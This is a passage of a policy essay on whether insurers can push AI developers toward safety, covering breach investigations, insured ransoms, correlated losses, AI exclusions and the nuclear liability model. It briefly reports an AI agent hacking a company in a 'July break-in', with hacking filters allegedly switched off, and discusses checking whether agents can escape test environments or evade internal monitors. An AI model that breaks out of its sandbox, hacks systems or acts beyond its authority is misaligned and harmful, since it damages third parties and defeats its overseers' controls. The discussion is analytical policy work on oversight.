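Insurers and brokers have the claims records to test whether a control works, but they also have an interest in a favorable answer. Simply comparing customers who have the control with those who don't could easily mislead them. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful and have a 2% chance of an attack each year, and the other half are careless and have a 6% chance. Endpoint software makes no difference to either group, but 75% of the careful companies have bought it and only 25% of the careless ones. Companies with the software would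 then have a 3% chance of an attack, compared with 5% for the rest, and the insurer could wrongly credit the software with cutting claims by 40%.

Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones has the same problem, because insurers turn away some of the riskiest applicants. A more convincing study would use renewal dates. If an insurer introduced a requirement in January, companies that renewed that month would have to comply almost a year before those that renewed in December. The renewal date probably has little to do with how careful a company is, so fewer claims among the January group before December would be good evidence that the requirement worked.

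The published research is mostly discouraging. In 2018, the law professor Shauhin Talesh described insurers as "compliance managers" for business. Schwarcz and colleagues list his article among works that see a role for insurers in improving security, but they call the evidence for this quite limited, citing a later study by Talesh and Bryan Cunningham. Woods, Böhme and colleagues also report in *Lessons Lost* (2023) that researchers see little effect of cyber insurance on preventive measures. Much of this research dates from 2022 or earlier, so it offers little evidence about what the newer requirements have achieved.

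### From the hotline to the missing report

Insurers' influence is more obvious after an attack. Schwarcz and two colleagues interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators about how companies respond to attacks. Woods and colleagues, including the same three researchers, combined many of these interviews with data on which firms insurers recommend.

Two American legal rules explain why lawyers are heavily involved. Attorney-client privilege keeps a client's communications with a lawyer out of court, and it can extend to a consultant who helps the lawyer give advice. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A company that hires investigators itself to find out how a hacker got in may have to give their report to the people suing it, but it has a better chance of keeping the report secret if a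 lawyer hires the investigators.

A typical investigation goes like this:

1. The company calls the hotline on its insurance policy, which often connects it straight to a law firm.
2. The lawyer helps choose a forensic firm to investigate, usually from a panel that the insurer has approved. These firms typically give the insurer a discount of about 30%.
3. The lawyer signs the contract with the forensic firm, and the contract says that the investigation is for legal advice. If the firm was already monitoring the company's network, the lawyer usually writes a new contract, and some lawyers insist on a different firm.
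4. The lawyer joins any conversation about what went wrong and limits who else hears it. Technical staff may have to leave a call once they have answered the investigators' questions.
5. The investigators explain their findings orally, and often never write a final report.
6. The lawyer gives the insurer a summary by phone.

None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups." A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days over whether a report could say a server was vulnerable.

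Written reports on breaches became rarer after a 2020 ruling against Capital One made lawyers doubt that they could keep them secret. One lawyer said that about 75% of his cases had produced a report before the ruling, and that more than 75% now did not. Their doubts seem reasonable, since courts ordered companies to hand over their consultants' material in nine of the twelve cases since 2015 that Greenwald discusses (*Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*, 2025). The companies that kept theirs private had run two separate investigations, one for the lawyers and one to fix the problem. The lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed mostly thought that running two investigations cost too much.

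### What the company and the insurer fail to learn

Some of the fixes a company needs are hard to explain on a call. One investigator gave the example of a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. Investigators also worry that staff who heard the advice will leave, and that the remaining staff will have no document to show the executives who control the budget. But lawyers have a reason to keep recommendations off paper. If investigators suggest nine improvements and the company makes only three, the other six could be used as evidence of negligence after the next breach.

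Many lawyers told the researchers that oral advice was good enough, and some dismissed written recommendations as generic advice or sales pitches. Investigators mostly disagreed. Both groups have an interest in the question, since the lawyers are defending their own methods and the investigators may hope to sell follow-up work. Woods and colleagues didn't think their interviewees could reliably tell how much any of this affected security. The interviews are good evidence that companies lose information, but they can't show how many later attacks succeed as a result.

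Insurers often learn little about how an attack succeeded. One of the largest American cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. A broker said that lawyers sometimes showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them keep copies or take photos. Suppose a company suffers a ransomware attack even though it required multi-factor authentication. The insurer may need to demand a stronger version if the attacker got around the second login step, but it needs to check that old accounts are protected too if he got in through one that wasn't. The insurer may not be able to find out which happened from a short phone call.

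Insurers accept this mainly because they also pay for the lawsuits. In a 2021 study, Daniel Woods, Tyler Moore and Andrew Simpson found from insurance prices that cover for litigation cost more than cover for ransomware or for notifying victims. Some insurers also fear losing customers if they demand reports, and one admitted that most insurers wouldn't know how to read a report. Law firms give insurers another reason for caution by advising companies, for example on JD Supra, that they can lose legal protection if they share findings with insurers.

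The secrecy seems excessive, because most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that specialist law firms may exaggerate the danger to protect their business. Four law firms have 38% of the relationships with insurers, and one of them is on 80% of insurers' panels. Woods and colleagues suggest that insurers could start by asking for written reports on minor incidents that are unlikely to reach court. When the researchers did their interviews, one insurer had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over all reports, but it wasn't yet pushing customers to accept it.

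The hotline can limit the damage from an attack, though it can also make the next one harder to prevent. A small company with no plan for an attack gets experienced help quickly, at prices the insurer has already negotiated. Woods and colleagues conclude that insurance has probably improved companies' planning for attacks.

### Insured ransoms

Paying a ransom can also help one victim at the expense of others. For example, a company might have to either pay a $1 million ransom or spend $5 million on repairs. If the payment encourages attacks that cost other companies $10 million, victims as a group would be better off if the company refused. An insurer that covers a tenth of the market would bear only $1 million of those later losses, so it would still prefer to pay.

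That is an argument against letting insurers cover ransoms, but a ban might not achieve much. An uninsured company has an even stronger reason to pay, because it bears almost none of the cost of later attacks on others. Insurers also argue that their services before and after an attack make ransomware attacks less likely and less damaging. *The Case for Banning (and Mandating) Ransomware Insurance*, a 2021 article by Kyle Logue and Adam Shniderman, rejects that argument, even though Logue is generally optimistic about insurers as regulators.

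### What an insurer could require of an AI developer

Some insurers already test AI systems before covering them. Brokers and insurers told the Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Hindustan Times, that insurers could also make safeguards a condition of cover. A developer might agree even if the policy covered only a small part of its possible losses, because a policy can reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk.

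A useful requirement has to be something that the insurer can check. The table gives some possibilities for a frontier developer.

| Safeguard | How an insurer could check it | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public model refuses dangerous requests | Try thousands of requests from outside | Rare failures, or changes after an update |
| Agents can't reach the internet during hacking tests | Hire specialists to try to break out of the test environment | A looser setup for one particular test |
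| Software monitors agents inside the company | Stage a harmless violation and see whether anyone notices | Agents that nobody connected to the monitor |
| Staff review risks before a release | Read the records | Reviews that never influence a decision |

An insurer can make only the first check without the developer's cooperation. That check would have been little help before the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI had allegedly switched off its hacking filters. An insurer that tested only the public version of ChatGPT might have found the filters working. To check the next two safeguards, an insurer would need access to the developer's internal systems, much as nuclear insurers have access to reactors. It would also have to return often, because a developer can change its test environment in an afternoon.

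Records are the easiest thing for insurers to request. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, says underwriters now ask AI companies for records such as evaluation results and descriptions of how people oversee their systems. Halbreich, who represents policyholders, notes that a risk manager can more easily vouch that a company policy exists than that employees follow it. He advises companies to avoid broader promises and to make sure a mistake in the application can't cancel the whole insurance policy.

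This is sensible advice for a policyholder, but it weakens the requirement. If an insurer can refuse a claim only when the company knowingly gave a false answer, executives have less reason to find out whether their answers are true. A harsher rule would give them more reason to check, but it could also hurt victims. If an insurer refused to pay because one agent had no monitor, and the developer couldn't afford the damages, the people the agent had harmed might get nothing.

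### Would developers hide what went wrong?

OpenAI's published reports on the July break-in disclosed much more than breach investigations usually do. But California accuses the company of keeping many other incidents from the public, so this case may not represent how developers typically behave.

Frontier developers might be less secretive than most victims of cyberattacks. Lawyers at expensive firms outside the insurers' panels were more likely to decide case by case whether to write a report, and a large developer can afford such a firm. The developer also needs to understand its own failures, because it will build its next model with many of the same methods. But lawyers were most reluctant to allow a report when the findings were bad and a lawsuit was likely, and both would probably be true of a serious AI accident.

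The interviews are more reassuring about testing before an accident. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits will discourage developers from looking for dangers. Companies face a similar threat when they test their own networks, because legal privilege rarely covers those tests, but most of the people interviewed thought companies did the tests anyway. Lawyers sometimes toned down the results. After one assessment with terrible results, a lawyer told the testers to leave their report as a draft. AI developers may be more reluctant to test, though, because a test that reveals a danger to the public could be much more damaging in court than one that finds a weak password.

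### Disclosure duties and strict liability

Trout thinks governments can reduce the motive for secrecy by requiring disclosure and assigning liability more clearly. He credits breach notification laws with making insurers and their customers focus more on preventing harm. The interviews give good reason to doubt this, because lawyers were moving away from written reports when all fifty states already had such laws. The laws require a company to disclose that a breach happened, but usually not to explain what it did wrong.

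Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting a company's own investigation from use in lawsuits, whether or not a lawyer was in charge and even if the company shared the findings with its insurer. In return, the company would have to disclose standard evidence that victims and regulators could use. The payment card industry already does something similar by requiring a certified investigator to examine a breach involving card data and share the findings with the industry's council.

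After an AI accident, the developer could be required to preserve and disclose its agents' logs and the test environment's settings, while its engineers' frank discussion of their mistakes stayed protected from disclosure. Victims would lose some useful evidence, but under current practice that evidence may never exist. Someone would still have to check that the logs were complete. Woods and colleagues suggest publicly funded investigations of cyberattacks, like the National Transportation Safety Board's investigations of plane crashes. Such investigations might be easier for frontier AI, since there are so few developers. California's SB 53 requires some disclosure but doesn't create this kind of protected investigation.

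Strict liability would remove one of the main reasons to hide an internal report. Suppose an AI accident causes $100 million of harm. Under negligence, the victims have a 30% chance of winning without the developer's report and an 80% chance with it, because it shows that the developer was careless. Writing the report therefore adds $50 million to the developer's expected damages. Under strict liability, carelessness doesn't matter, so the victims might have a 90% chance with or without the report, and writing it wouldn't add to the developer's expected damages.

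That assumes everyone knows whose AI caused the harm. If an unidentified agent hacked a company, the victims might have a 5% chance of winning without the developer's report and a 90% chance with it. The report would then add $85 million to the developer's expected damages, and strict liability would give the developer more reason to keep the accident secret. In such a case, a duty to report accidents would matter more than a change in the liability rule.

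Weil's punitive damages could also bring back the incentive for secrecy. Under his plan, if an internal report persuaded a jury that a $1 trillion catastrophe was 0.1 percentage points more likely, the developer would owe another $1 billion. Strict liability would therefore encourage more openness if it came with a rule protecting honest investigations, or without punitive damages.

### Denying cover to directors

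David Sacks has suggested a way to put pressure on executives themselves, although he says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI are "becoming a panic." If an insurer refused to cover executives over a safety problem that staff had reported internally, the executives might have to pay for their own lawyers and any damages, unless the company paid.

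An executive would have a strong personal reason to fix a problem after seeing such a report, but an equally strong reason to avoid seeing it in the first place. He could discourage employees from writing things down, or have them take every safety concern to a lawyer first, as companies already do after a data breach. Halbreich's advice on insurance applications could add to the temptation, because he recommends terms under which a false statement ends cover only for the people responsible for it, or only if certain executives knew about it.

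Managers' knowledge already matters in shareholder lawsuits. National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026) describes a case against Upstart, a lender whose shares fell after its AI model performed badly. Investors allege that managers knew about the model's problems. The article adds that insurers have started to exclude or limit AI claims in directors' and officers' policies. If a policy excluded all AI claims, directors could not lose cover for them by ignoring a safety report, but their own money would still be at risk.

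Sacks's idea would work better if cover depended on how executives responded to employees' reports of problems. An insurer could refuse to cover an executive who buried a report or punished the employee who wrote it, but continue to cover one who investigated promptly, even if the problem turned out to be serious. The insurer would still need a way to learn about buried reports, perhaps by letting employees contact it directly.

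## Losses that strike many policyholders at once, and the cover AI developers can buy

Insurers may want to exclude AI claims even from the policies of customers they consider careful. A careful customer can still suffer a loss that begins in software it shares with thousands of other businesses, and an insurer that covers many of those businesses would have to pay all their claims at once. Insurers call these correlated losses.

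### Why pooling fails

An insurer can promise to pay for accidents far larger than any one premium because it expects most of its customers to have none in a given year. An insurer covering 100 of the invented companies, each with a 10% chance of a $100 million accident that year, expects ten accidents costing $1 billion in total. If the accidents are independent, the chance of more than 18 is below 0.5%, so $1.8 billion is enough to pay every claim in all but the worst year in 200, which is roughly the standard European rules set.

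Now suppose each company has a 9% chance of an accident of its own, and there is also a 1% chance each year that a fault in software they all use costs every company $100 million. Expected claims are almost the same, but in a year when the shared fault occurs, the insurer owes $10 billion.

| | Independent accidents | 1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $1 billion | About $1 billion |
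| Money needed to survive all but the worst year in 200 | $1.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Amount needed beyond $1 billion of premiums | $0.8 billion | $9 billion |
| Premium per company if investors want a 10% return on that amount | $10.8 million | $19 million |

The price nearly doubles even though the average company is no more dangerous. A company that could survive a $100 million loss would do better to go without insurance than to pay $19 million a year to cover an expected loss of $10 million. This is why LawAI treats insurers' capacity as scarce. Available capital limits that capacity, and volatile losses tie up more capital.

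Selling more policies doesn't protect an insurer against a fault that its policyholders share. Quadrupling the number of insured companies to 400 cuts the typical yearly swing in claims from 30% of the expected total to 15% if accidents are independent, but with a shared fault it makes the worst year four times as expensive. Insurers can pass some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, but a large enough event would hit many insurers that use the same reinsurers.

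Correlation also makes an insurer less useful as a safety inspector. Only the supplier can repair the shared software, and it may be insured elsewhere or not at all. Inspecting the 100 companies therefore won't prevent the fault, though their insurer could ask them to keep a backup system or limit how many of one supplier's customers it covers.

### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malicious code in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. The code, known as NotPetya, spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine and made the computers it reached unusable. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. Insurers paid about $3 billion of it.

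Three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw that the malware exploited. But NotPetya also stole passwords, which let it spread from one machine without the fix to others that had it. Better maintenance would have reduced the damage, but a company that maintained most of its machines well could still have lost its network.

Property Claim Services, which estimates insured losses, attributed about 90% of the insured total to silent cover. Insurers had therefore taken on most of this risk without charging for it. The drug company Merck lost the use of more than 40,000 computers and claimed $1.4 billion, mainly under property policies that covered every risk they didn't exclude. Its insurers refused to pay, citing the policies' exclusion of "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

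A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion in Merck's property policy required some kind of military action, and didn't apply to a cyberattack that had reached a drug company through accounting software. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

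Insurers had begun to rewrite their policies by then. Lloyd's told insurers in its market to state in their property policies, from 2020, whether cyber losses were covered. In August 2022, it told them to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, including attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Lloyd's issued another bulletin in 2024, and exclusions for state-sponsored attacks are now widespread, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts.

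These rules didn't end the uncertainty. Lloyd's let insurers choose whether to cover computers outside the country under attack, so a bystander like Merck might be covered under one policy but not another. Somebody also has to establish who was behind an attack, and the American and British governments took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya.

An exclusion restores the company's incentive to protect itself, because the company would bear the loss. But its insurer no longer saves money by preventing the excluded attacks. The effect on security may be small in this case, since many defenses that stop criminals also slow down a government's hackers.

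### CrowdStrike and the request for a backstop

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Parametrix, which models and insures cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this. Many policies pay for lost business only after an outage has lasted several hours, and large companies have large deductibles.

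Cyber insurers survived the CrowdStrike outage easily, partly because their customers bore most of the cost. It was also a fairly mild test, because CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update within about an hour and a half and nobody was trying to make the damage worse. A malicious update could have destroyed data on the same machines.

Insurers and brokers have asked the American government to share the cost of catastrophic cyberattacks. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended that officials assess whether such attacks warranted federal insurance. The Treasury asked for public comments later that year. In 2024, Zurich, a large insurer, and Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, jointly called for a partnership between government and industry, but Congress doesn't appear to have created one.

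The United States has a federal program that shares insurers' losses from terrorism, and it can apply to cyber policies. But it pays only if officials certify the event as an act of terrorism, which would rule out an accident like CrowdStrike's and might rule out an attack for profit or espionage. Insurers say a government backstop would let them sell larger policies. It would also give them less reason to find out how many customers depend on the same supplier, unless the government left them with a good part of the loss.

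### Thousands of businesses, a few models

AI could produce the same kind of loss. CSIS points out that thousands of unrelated companies now use a handful of models for hiring, lending, medical work and customer service. If a faulty update to one model cost 10,000 businesses $1 million each, the losses would total $10 billion, more than twice what American cyber insurers outside the surplus lines market collected in premiums in 2021. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses."

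Businesses that use the same model may use it very differently. One might let it send refunds automatically, while another has an employee check every answer. A fault that badly damages the first business's finances might only inconvenience the second. Losses from a shared model are therefore correlated but not identical, and an insurer can reduce its exposure by asking what each customer lets the model do.

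AI could also increase correlated losses under ordinary cyber policies, even for an insurer whose customers don't use AI. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw* suggests that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could make effective cyberattacks easier to carry out. It advises actuaries to reconsider how often they expect attacks, especially where many customers rely on the same cloud provider.

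The size of AI losses is hard to predict, even for one company. CSIS lists examples ranging from an Air Canada chatbot dispute worth 812 Canadian dollars to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Between them are a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup and a $110 million defamation claim against Google. These cases may have little in common beyond AI, but if insurers put them all in a single category, the average loss will be of almost no use for predicting the next claim.

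### Three standard exclusions

Most businesses that use AI have general liability insurance, which covers injuries to outsiders and damage to their property. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms for these policies. Since January 2026 it has offered insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Two articles in National Law Review describe the exclusions.

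| Form | What it removes if the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work |

If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure him, a policy with CG 40 47 would probably not pay. A policy with only CG 40 48 could still pay for the injury, but not for a claim that the chatbot had falsely called him a thief.

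The reach of an AI exclusion depends largely on how closely AI has to be connected to the harm. According to the second National Law Review article, "arising out of" is often broader than businesspeople expect, and AI may not have to be the only cause. The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI in several specialty policies. If a firm's AI scheduling software sent a consultant to the wrong meeting, and the client sued over bad advice he gave there, Berkley might argue that the exclusion applied.

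Courts haven't yet tested these exclusions. The Merck ruling suggests that judges may read them narrowly, but Merck's insurers relied on old language about war. An insurer that writes "artificial intelligence" into a policy will find it easier to persuade a judge that it meant to exclude AI.

### Exclusions filed and exclusions used

By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to a review of filings cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The retreat may be smaller than that total makes it look. If the review counted each form in each state separately, an insurer that filed all three forms everywhere would account for 147 filings, and 16 such insurers would account for nearly all of them. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026.

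Regulators have mostly allowed insurers to exclude AI-related damages. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information, a technology publication, that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

Approval allows an insurer to use the exclusion but doesn't require it to. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal, in the report carried by Hindustan Times, that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. AIG has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion. Chubb also has the option. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of AI exclusions so far as limited and advises businesses to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or data, which an insurer could apply to an AI claim without mentioning AI.

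In August, Jergler (2026) wrote in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI, and ISO is considering further exclusions for AI agents. But a month later, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to a think tank's report described by Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. CSIS expects exclusions could become normal at the next round of renewals, which would be the first real evidence that insurers are withdrawing on a large scale.

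A chart that CSIS reproduces from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, is better evidence that a business needs several policies than that insurers have stopped covering AI. It compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But no business expects every type of policy to cover every risk. A patent dispute, for example, counts as excluded under everything except specialist intellectual property insurance.

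### Marsh's objection

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wants insurers not to use the exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would increase disputes and uncertainty about cover. According to the Wall Street Journal, he said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. But he accepted that AI agents create some new risks that insurers, brokers and clients need to manage together.

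Marsh represents the businesses that buy insurance, so it prefers broad cover. Its threat may be one reason insurers haven't used exclusions more. But silent cover causes disputes, as Merck found, and it does little to encourage safety. Like the invented company with the flat premium, a business with silent cover pays the same whether or not anyone checks its chatbot's answers.

An exclusion at least makes the business bear its own AI losses. The business could then check the chatbot more carefully, stop using it, or buy a separate AI policy from an insurer that asks how it uses AI. Marsh is right that exclusions can be bad for customers, and they can be worse for victims if a small business can't afford to pay damages. But unpriced silent cover probably deters carelessness less than an exclusion does, and both deter it less than cover whose price depends on how careful the business is.

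Businesses can already buy some cover of that kind. CSIS reports that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy in June 2026, and that Beazley, a competitor, asks customers how they govern AI before covering them. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy from January 2027 for small businesses that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy would cover agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval.

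These policies have gaps too. Bloomberg Law reports that some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model reaches its answers, so a strict reading of that exclusion could leave a business with very little cover.

### What developers can buy

Insurance for companies that use AI does little to protect the companies that build it. A bakery that uses an AI model might find $1 million of cover enough, but the frontier developer that built the model could face thousands of lawsuits over it.

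Munich Re sells policies of up to $50 million that cover errors by AI models, and CSIS says specialist AI policies are generally capped at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That is about a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

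Developers apparently want more cover than they can buy. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the specialist insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." He has an interest in saying that demand for his product is strong. If he is right, that is evidence against the worry that overconfident developers wouldn't want insurance, unless they want it mainly to reassure investors.

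Anthropic warned in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, that the whole insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. More capital would fix only the lack of capacity. Anthropic added that it might not find cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", as quoted by National Law Review.

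Companies have a legal incentive to list every possible risk in such a filing, because shareholders may sue over an omitted risk. The warning is therefore not an estimate of how much insurers could pay, but it is consistent with what brokers say. Kalinich has said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers, although the largest companies can buy billions of dollars of cover for more familiar risks such as property damage.

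A developer's existing policies may also not cover an accident like the July break-in. Stewarts compares the victim's insurance with the developer's. Typical cyber policies cover unauthorized access whoever or whatever is responsible, and few insurers have excluded attacks by AI agents. So the bookings company in the earlier example could probably claim for its $500,000 of repairs, and perhaps for its lost fees.

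The developer's cyber policy might not help, because it mainly covers problems in the developer's own systems. The developer's errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional work, generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the company. If nobody can identify a human mistake, the insurer may refuse to pay. This matters less under negligence, because the developer usually wouldn't be liable without such a mistake. Under the strict liability that Weil proposes, the developer could owe damages for an accident that its policy didn't cover.

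An insurer that pays the bookings company's claim would normally take over the company's right to sue the developer. This helps deter developers, because an insurer with hundreds of similar claims can spend much more on lawyers than a single small business can. The insurer would still face the same difficulties in proving its case and recovering financial losses.

OpenAI caps its liability to business customers at a year's fees, much as it does for consumers, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. A hospital that had paid $200,000 in the past year and lost $5 million because of a faulty answer would have to bear at least $4.8 million itself or claim on its own insurance. The main exception is intellectual property, where developers promise to cover customers' losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed uncapped promises of this general kind, known as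 indemnities. If one adverse ruling led many customers to claim under the same indemnity, Anthropic would face all those claims at once.

### Does refusing cover make developers safer?

A developer without insurance can pay damages from its own money, which is called self-insurance. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The copyright settlement was about 1% of that. But the money isn't set aside for victims, and Anthropic has committed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years.

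An uninsured developer has a strong incentive to prevent losses it can afford to pay for, like the invented company that had liability but no insurance and took the $2 million precaution. Refusing to insure such a developer removes moral hazard. If insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, refusing to insure them may make the public safer than selling them cheap policies.

The drawback is that the developer doesn't have to persuade anyone outside the company. If it is overconfident, it can skip the precaution without an insurer asking why, and it pays no premium that would show how dangerous an outsider thinks its models are. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. As CSIS points out, a captive only moves money from one part of the company to another. Buying reinsurance would bring some outside scrutiny,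 because the reinsurer would want to know what it was covering.

Frontier AI developers have grown extremely fast without full insurance cover. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Investors who had read its warning about uninsured losses were apparently still eager to buy its shares, and Bloomberg Law notes reports that they ordered six times as many as it was offering. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, but this may be true only of businesses such as a small supplier whose customers demand proof of insurance.

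With a small policy, a developer would keep most of the risk while an insurer inspected its systems. At the rates Trout estimated for catastrophic AI losses, a $50 million policy would cost $3 million to $5 million a year, enough to pay for some testing. But because the insurer could lose at most $50 million, it would gain little from preventing a much larger accident. Suppose a $5 million precaution cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. On average, it would save the insurer $250,000 a year and the developer nearly $50 million. The insurer might ask for tests before agreeing to the policy, but it couldn't offer a discount large enough to change the developer's mind about a precaution like this.

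## Making developers answer for harms they could not pay for

An insurer that can lose only $50 million has little reason to prevent a $10 billion accident. A developer is in a similar position when the harm it could cause exceeds everything it owns. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay all the damages a court might award, and the damages it can't pay don't deter it.

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. That harm is less than a third of Weil's $16 trillion estimate for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. Society's expected loss is $5 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $2.5 billion but the developer's by only $250 million,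 so the developer would skip it even under strict liability.

The developer's expected loss is probably lower than that, because its market value is based on future profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out before victims were paid. Trout adds that young AI companies consist largely of algorithms and staff, and that California lets staff leave for a competitor. A smaller effect encourages safety spending. If the developer goes bankrupt, victims can't collect what it has already spent on safety, so in effect it gets its precautions at a discount. At a 0.1% risk, the discount on a $1 billion precaution is about $1 million.

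Trout found that other problems matter more when he tested developers against a liability of only $20 billion, which a company like Google could easily pay. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. That is only his intuition, but Anthropic now has more than $80 billion in cash. In January 2026, Trout accepted that a large enough catastrophe, or a collapse in investors' confidence, would leave AI companies unable to pay.

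Research on pollution finds strong evidence that companies take less care when they can't pay for the damage. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies also suggests that compulsory insurance can make them more careful. But no insurer could cover $5 trillion in damage the way it could cover a polluted well.

### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s. Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers weren't selling it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 directed victims' claims to the plant's operator and required operators to carry insurance. In return, it limited how much the industry would have to pay.

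Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover:

1. Commercial insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, through American Nuclear Insurers, a company they formed to share the risk.
2. The nuclear industry pays roughly the next $13 billion. After an accident at any reactor, the owners of every reactor owe a share, which would be about $130 million each for 100 reactors.
3. The government takes on the rest. Since the industry owes nothing beyond the first two layers, victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress.

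Nuclear operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout offers as a model for AI. But it mainly pays for damage to its members' own plants, while American Nuclear Insurers pays claims by outsiders. An AI mutual of the kind Trout wants would cover outsiders' claims, so it could save money by helping its members defeat victims in court, which the nuclear mutual cannot do when a member's reactor is wrecked.

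Critics have long doubted that there would be enough money to compensate victims of a nuclear accident. Reitze and Rowe (1987) warned of "only the illusion of coverage" and wanted utilities to set up their own compensation fund if insurers wouldn't offer enough coverage. A report hosted by the environmental group Riverkeeper (2011) warned that subsidiaries that own nuclear plants might be unable to pay their share of the second layer, leaving taxpayers with the cost. It also criticized the federal regulator for not making parent companies guarantee other safety costs. An AI developer might similarly try to put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

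### One accident in 400 reactor-years

The nuclear insurers used a very different method to reach their estimate of one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, which Trout considers more accurate than the government's estimate of one in 20,000.

The government's figure comes from the Rasmussen Report of 1975, whose engineers worked out how pumps, valves and operators might fail and calculated how often a reactor's core would melt. The insurers' figure is inferred from the premiums they charged. Trout takes it from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a 1981 study by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues that was mainly about how utilities could pay to decommission their plants. The study appeared two years after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, an accident the government's engineers could not have taken into account.

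Premiums are only a rough guide to what insurers believe, because they include overheads, profit and an allowance for uncertainty, and a policy may also pay for accidents that don't damage the core. Nuclear insurers had also refunded about three-quarters of their premiums, according to *Price-Anderson Act*, an early account of the insurers' view.

Suppose a policy costs $400,000 a year and pays $160 million after a serious accident. The premium divided by the payout gives an implied annual risk of 1 in 400. If the insurer expects to refund three-quarters of the premium, the expected net price is $100,000 and the implied risk is 1 in 1,600.

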